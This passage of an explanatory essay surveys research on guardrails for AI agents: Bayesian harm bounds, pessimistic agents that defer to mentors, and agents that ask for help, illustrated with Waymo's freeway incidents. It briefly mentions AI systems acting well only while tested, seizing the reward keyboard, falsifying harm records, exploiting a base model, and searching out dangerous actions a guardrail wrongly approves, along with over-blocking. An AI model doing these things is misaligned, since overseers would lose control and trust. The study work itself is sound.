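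Waymo's results have carried over well between cities. In Atlanta, which Waymo added to its analysis in June 2026, its cars have had 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 8.6 million miles. Freeways have gone less smoothly, and Waymo's human benchmark doesn't include freeway driving.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 and that another incident involved a car on Highway 280 trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The department said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo replied that the incidents near the Highway 101 site had caused no collisions or injuries.

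Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. This was its second freeway halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

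Nobody has published a comparable freeway crash rate, so the ban doesn't prove that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. It may even lead to more deaths if passengers switch to human drivers who are worse. But the incidents show that cars with a very good record on city streets can still mishandle a freeway closure. The department also had good reason not to wait for a death. A car among road workers is an obvious danger the first time it happens, whereas reaching 80% confidence that freeways are no more dangerous for the cars would take some 170 million freeway miles in Zhao and colleagues' example.

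The three cars entering the same closure also pose a problem for the arithmetic, because both RAND's calculation and the conservative one treat each mile as an independent trial with the same chance of a death. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so a million miles on ordinary roads provide little evidence about how they will handle a closure that none of them has met. Waymo usually prepares for new conditions through closed courses and phased testing on public roads, where it can stage closures instead of waiting for its passengers to encounter one.

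## An AI agent whose actions can be blocked

A regulator has to license a whole design at once, but a program that supervises an AI agent can check each action just before the agent takes it. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio explains why testing beforehand isn't enough. Tests are spot checks that can reveal bad behaviour, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the system is safe. Conditions in use may differ from those in the test, and the system may recognize the test and behave well until it ends.

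*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail, a program that blocks any action whose probability of harm is above a limit. That probability depends on how the world works, which is uncertain. The guardrail has many theories of how the world works, each with a posterior probability, and they may give different probabilities of harm for the same action. It uses the highest probability of harm given by any theory that is still plausible.

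### Which theories count as plausible

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One theory is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote gives the wrong answer if the member with the right theory is outvoted. The committee's highest estimate of harm, however, can't be lower than that member's. In practice, some theories fit the data much worse than others, and a committee that admitted all of them would hardly ever approve anything, so it needs a rule for which theories to admit.

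Rank the theories from most to least probable given the data $D$, and call them $i_1, i_2, i_3$ and so on. The plausible set is

$$I^{\alpha} = \Big\{\, i_n : P(i_n \mid D) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(i_m \mid D) \Big\}.$$

The guardrail considers a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the summed posteriors of that theory and every theory ranked above it. A lower $\alpha$ includes more theories and makes the guardrail more cautious.

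Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's computers is about to delete some old files, and the guardrail's limit on the probability of harm is 5%.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The files are spare copies | 70% | 0.1% |
| A few people still use them | 25% | 1% |
| They are the only backup | 5% | 50% |

The average probability of harm is 0.07% + 0.25% + 2.5% = 2.8%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the deletion. With $\alpha = 0.03$, the plausible set includes the backup theory because its 5% is more than 3% of the total. The highest plausible estimate is then 50%, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the backup theory is excluded, the highest estimate is 1%, and the guardrail allows the deletion.

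A theorem connects $\alpha$ to a guarantee. If

$$\alpha < \delta \times P(\text{true theory}),$$

where $P$ is the prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the highest plausible estimate is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. If the three theories started out equally probable, $\alpha = 0.03$ gives a guarantee of at least 90%, since 0.03 is less than 0.1 × 1/3. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the guarantee is below 70%.

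The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, which doesn't rise on average when the true theory generates the data. The reciprocal therefore has at most a one in ten chance of ever growing tenfold. If the chance were higher, stopping as soon as it grew tenfold would give an average above its starting value. So with probability at least 90%, the true theory's posterior never falls below a tenth of where it started, and a small enough $\alpha$ keeps the theory in the set.

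For the component from the ten-day game, which can only be "good" or "bad", this guardrail is a confidence constraint with a threshold of $1-\alpha$. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the component must succeed four times in a row before its first use. A 90% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below 0.05, which raises the number of successes to five.

With many theories, the resemblance can fail. Suppose one theory, with a posterior of 50%, implies that an action is safe, and a hundred variants of another, with 0.5% each, imply that it is dangerous. With $\alpha = 0.03$, none of the variants is included in the set, so the guardrail allows an action that has a 50% chance of being dangerous. The theorem still holds: if each theory started with a probability of about 1%, a 90% guarantee would require an $\alpha$ below 0.001, which would include all the variants. But nobody can choose $\alpha$ sensibly without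 knowing how finely the program divides up its theories.

### Ten arms that can explode

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten possible features, which the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally probable and updates its beliefs after each pull. It chooses partly at random but favours arms with higher expected rewards.

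If a reward exceeds about 4.1, the expected average reward of the best arm, the machine explodes and the game ends. Otherwise the game lasts 25 pulls. Bengio and colleagues made high rewards dangerous to imitate cases in which profit conflicts with safety. An arm that averages 2 sets off an explosion on 1.7% of pulls, one that averages 3 on 13%, and one that averages 4 on 45%.

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each of several limits and compared four guardrails. The first uses the true list, which a real guardrail wouldn't have. The second averages over all lists, weighted by their posteriors. The third uses the most cautious plausible list. The fourth uses the list with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. They prove that the fourth guardrail's estimate is eventually at least as high as the true risk if the observations are independent draws from one fixed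 distribution. That assumption fails in this game because the agent changes its choices as it learns.

The cheating guardrail had almost no explosions when the limit was low enough, but many at a limit of 10%. The averaging guardrail had none at low limits and many at higher ones, and generally earned less reward than the cheating one. Results for the most cautious plausible list depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. This increased reward up to a point, but at the 10% limit early explosions took away more reward than the bolder choices added. With $\alpha$ near 0, it blocked almost everything, much like the fourth guardrail, so explosions and rewards were both low. For values in between, it did about as well as the averaging guardrail, sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward and sometimes the reverse.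 The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer it to a simple average.

The game's rules show why a low $\alpha$ is so restrictive. Before the first pull, with a limit of 10%, the guardrails allow these shares of arms on average:

| Estimate of harm based on | Share of arms allowed |
|---|---|
| The true list | 53% |
| The average over all lists | 38% |
| The most cautious of all 1,024 lists | 5.5% |

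On the most cautious list, every feature adds to the reward, so the guardrail allows only arms with at most two features. In 57% of games, all ten arms have more than two, so the guardrail blocks them all and the game ends before the agent has learned anything.

A higher $\alpha$ avoids this but gives up any meaningful guarantee. When all the lists are equally probable, the plausible set holds about $1/\alpha$ lists, so an $\alpha$ of 0.1 admits ten of the 1,024, and the program's tie-breaking order determines which ten. In this game, a 90% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below one in 10,000, which admits every list at the start and makes the guardrail useless at first.

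In a separate test, the agent pulled arms at random with no guardrail. The highest plausible estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, mostly because of the safer arms. For arms whose true chance of exploding was 50%, a guardrail with a high $\alpha$ usually underestimated the risk.

### Small risks add up

Even a guardrail that knows the true theory limits only one action at a time. If every pull had exactly the permitted 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls would be

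$$1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 93\%.$$

The risk in the slot-machine game is lower, because average rewards are whole numbers and no arm is exactly at the limit. The riskiest arm that the cheating guardrail allows averages 2, and pulling it 25 times gives a 35% chance of an explosion. That is still more than three times the 10% that someone reading the limit might expect.

To keep the total risk to 10% over 25 equally risky actions, the limit for each has to be about 0.4%. For a million actions, it has to be about one in ten million. Doubt about the theories doesn't accumulate in this way, because the $1-\delta$ guarantee covers all actions at once.

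Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, acknowledge that many individually acceptable outputs could add up to a large risk, and suggest a total risk budget. The system could divide the budget equally among its outputs or keep a running account, which would let it allow more risk for an important action and less for the rest. They leave the details to future work, but one option they list, resetting the account after each episode, would let risk build up across episodes. If a million conversations each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%.

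### Deferring to a mentor

A blocked agent cannot show that the guardrail was wrong. The component's owner can learn from tests while the rule forbids using the component, but the slot-machine agent learns only by pulling arms. To limit overcaution, Bengio and colleagues suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, an idea from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020).

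Their agent ranks its models of the world by posterior and keeps the most probable ones, adding them in order until their combined posterior exceeds a fraction $\beta$. It then finds the policy whose lowest expected reward under any of those models is highest, much as Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule does for Julie's bets. In the file example, an agent with $\beta = 0.9$ would ignore the backup theory, but one with $\beta = 0.97$ would consider it. The ignored models have a combined posterior below $1-\beta$, so an action that is safe under every model the agent keeps is safe with a probability above $\beta$. This holds even if a dangerous theory is split into a hundred variants, because the limit applies to the combined posterior of all the ignored models.

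At each step the agent can also defer to a mentor, such as a human, who then chooses the action. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and estimates the reward the mentor would get. It defers if that reward is more than its own worst-case reward plus a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case reward is zero. The agent then learns from the mentor's choices what happens in situations it was too pessimistic to enter itself.

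Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has never happened before. For a given type of event, this holds for the agent's whole lifetime with a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

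where $w$ is the prior probability of the true model. The proof uses a second model that matches the true one until the event happens and gives zero reward forever after, and $c$ is that model's prior relative to the true one's. As long as the agent keeps the second model in mind, causing the event has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent does something else or defers.

Nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad or how to recognize them. But the theorem also covers good events, so the same pessimism could stop the agent from being the first to cure a disease. The agent may also need to be extremely pessimistic. If $w$ is 10% and $c$ is one in a thousand, 99% assurance requires a $\beta$ of 99.9999%.

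michaelcohen (2020), as Cohen signs a forum post about the paper, writes that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that made it safe. Rohin Shah replies there that it might end up always deferring. The theorem rules that out in the long run but doesn't say how long the run is. Cohen also says that nobody could actually run the agent, since it considers far too many models, and that a practical approximation might lose the safety results.

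The post also explains how pessimism could stop an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose the operators reward the agent by typing on a keyboard. The agent may suspect that its reward depends on how satisfied they are, or that it depends only on which keys someone presses. The two theories fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the keyboard. An agent that went by the second theory alone might take over the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that still finds the first theory plausible expects a takeover to displease the operators, so it leaves the keyboard alone. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about harm and records of harm. With a low enough $\alpha$, the guardrail keeps both the theory about harm and the theory about records, and can block the first attempt to falsify the record, provided that tampering counts as harm.

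*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why an agent needs outside help if mistakes can be permanent. Suppose one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further information, an agent can find out which is which only by risking the bad one. Plaut and colleagues also object to measuring an agent's performance from the state it has reached, as Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee does. An agent that has already caused a permanent disaster still scores well by that measure, because the mentor couldn't do any better from there. Cohen and Hutter rely on their separate safety theorem to make such a disaster unlikely.

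Plaut and colleagues study an agent that asks a mentor for help whenever its situation is unlike any it has seen. They prove that its rate of asking and its average loss per step, compared with the mentor starting from the same place, both fall to zero. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Progress may be slow, however, because if situations differ in $n$ ways, the bound on the average loss after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when $n = 1$ and about four million times as many when $n = 10$.

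*Learning When Not to Learn* (2026) considers an agent that has nobody to ask but can abstain, for a reward of zero, when a single action could do irreparable damage.

### An average that leaves too much open

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues found in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that averaging over theories can also undermine a common way of training language models. In this method, developers train a model to earn reward but penalize it for straying from a base model that has learned to imitate people. If the base model gives some behaviour a probability of $q$, a model that always behaves that way incurs a penalty of $\log_2(1/q)$ bits.

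In unfamiliar situations, an ideal imitator that averages over many theories of how people behave can't rule out much. It may assign a probability of one in a million to an action that no person it learned from would ever take. The penalty for taking that action is then only about 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per word over a thousand words, so a per-word limit that looks strict can still allow it.

Cohen and colleagues trained a language model in this way and found that it exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours. The result was bad but not catastrophic. To fix this, they propose a base model that asks for help when it is uncertain, which changes the principle to "Don't do anything I mightn't do." They could not test the proposal because the ideal version takes too much computation and they had no good approximation.

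### Learning when to be careful

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) produced cautious behavior with ordinary neural networks. The agent sees a handwritten digit and gets a reward of 1 for naming it correctly and 0 for a wrong answer. It can also ask for help, which always gives a reward of 0.25. After training, the researchers showed it pictures of clothing and letters, for which it had never received a reward.

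The agent uses many networks trained to predict the reward for each action. Their predictions are similar for digits, which were in the training data, but can differ for a boot. To choose an action, the agent repeatedly draws $N$ of the networks and adjusts its policy to increase the average reward predicted by the $k$ least favourable. The agent is not told that asking for help is the safe option.

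The most cautious version used the worst one of 20 networks. It asked for help on fewer than 2% of digits and still named nearly all of them correctly. On unfamiliar pictures, the results depended on how it looked for the worst network:

| Pictures | One worst case for the whole set | A worst case for each picture |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | up to 6% | 68% |

Judging each picture separately made the agent ask much more often, just as a limit on each decision constrains the robot in the cave more than a limit on the whole plan does. Many of the letters it still didn't ask about looked like digits, such as "o" and "s".

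The agent also needed enough training to learn caution. When the networks had seen only 1% of the training pictures and the rewards were slightly noisy, the agent didn't become more cautious, because the networks hadn't yet learned that asking for help brings a small but reliable reward. The agent did become more cautious when the networks had seen 10% of the pictures.

In a simple driving game, agents learned on roads with obstacles only on the shoulder. When obstacles then appeared on the road, agents that considered less favourable predictions drove more slowly and hit fewer of them, while the others almost always drove at full speed. Both tasks are small, and the method assumes that the agent knows what its actions will do and is uncertain only about the reward.

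*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) followed this up with a simulated robot that waters plants and sees its reward only when someone is monitoring it. It can ask for monitoring for a small penalty. A robot that treated unseen rewards as zero never stopped asking. One that learned to predict the unseen rewards soon stopped and watered the plants well. But such predictions can carry over to situations where they are wrong, and the researchers used the same worst-case method to make the robot cautious there.

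### When the estimates are wrong

The guardrail's guarantees all depend on exact posteriors, which no practical system can compute. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the posteriors and to search for the most cautious plausible theory. If the error never exceeds one percentage point, the guardrail can enforce a 5% limit by setting its threshold at 4%.

A margin like this is less reliable when the agent is looking for actions that pass. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous action in a thousand. An agent that proposes dangerous actions at random will rarely get one through, but an agent that searches through 10,000 of them will find, on average, about ten that pass. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem.

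*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* offers a partial answer. Its guardrail relies on a predictor whose training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. The predictor therefore has no incentive to help a harmful plan succeed, and to let such a plan through, it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that could do widespread harm only if the guardrail missed 10,000 separate dangers. If each miss had a 1% chance and the misses were independent, the chance of missing all of them would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. But one misconception could cause all 10,000 misses, much as Waymo's cars made the same mistake at the same closure. The paper's theorem doesn't assume independence, but it depends on how rare dangerous predictors are and how much training favours them, and nobody can calculate either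 directly. Testing could show that dangerous predictors are common, but it couldn't confirm that they are rare.

This later guardrail also measures harm differently, by comparing the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it withholds one. Raising the risk from 0.01% to 1% multiplies the odds by about 100, while raising it from 30% to 31% hardly changes them. A fixed 5% limit on risk would allow the first increase and forbid the second. The comparison makes sense only if withholding an answer is safe, which it wouldn't be for the insulin controller. The guardrail also applies a cautious threshold to a single estimate that approximates the average over theories, instead of looking for the most cautious plausible theory.

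More computation can't help if the guardrail's set of theories doesn't include the true one. Suppose a component fails in 5% of its uses, but the only theories are failure rates of 1% and 50%. The data fit 1% much better, so the guardrail assigns it almost all the probability and drops the other theory. Its most cautious estimate is then a fifth of the true risk, and further data only increase the probability it assigns to 1%. Bengio and colleagues describe a case in which the posterior never settles. If a coin is fair but the only theories are that it favours heads or favours tails by the same amount, the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

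Adding a 5% theory would fix the component, but nobody can list every way the world might work. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories, like those people use when they imagine what could go wrong before doing something dangerous. The guardrail might then need to be right only about the relevant danger, but they have not yet derived such a bound.
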